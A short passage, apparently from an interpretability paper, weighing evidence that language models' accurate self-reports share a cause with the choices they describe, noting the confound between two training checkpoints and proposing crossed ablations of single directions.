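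This is the best evidence so far that an accurate report can share a cause with the behavior it describes, but it rests on fewer than 32 independent cases. Every accurate model was built on the later checkpoint, which had three times as much training, and every inaccurate one on the earlier checkpoint. The comparison is therefore between two checkpoints, and the extra training could have changed the similarity for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Within the earlier checkpoint, characters with more similar estimates got more accurate reports, but the correlation was only 0.20 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.38).

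Intervening on whole matrices is also imprecise. One matrix can hold many directions, so choices and reports might rely on different parts of the same matrix. The two checkpoints would be well suited to a crossed ablation of single directions, because they come from the same training run and both make good choices, but only one accurately reports how it makes them.
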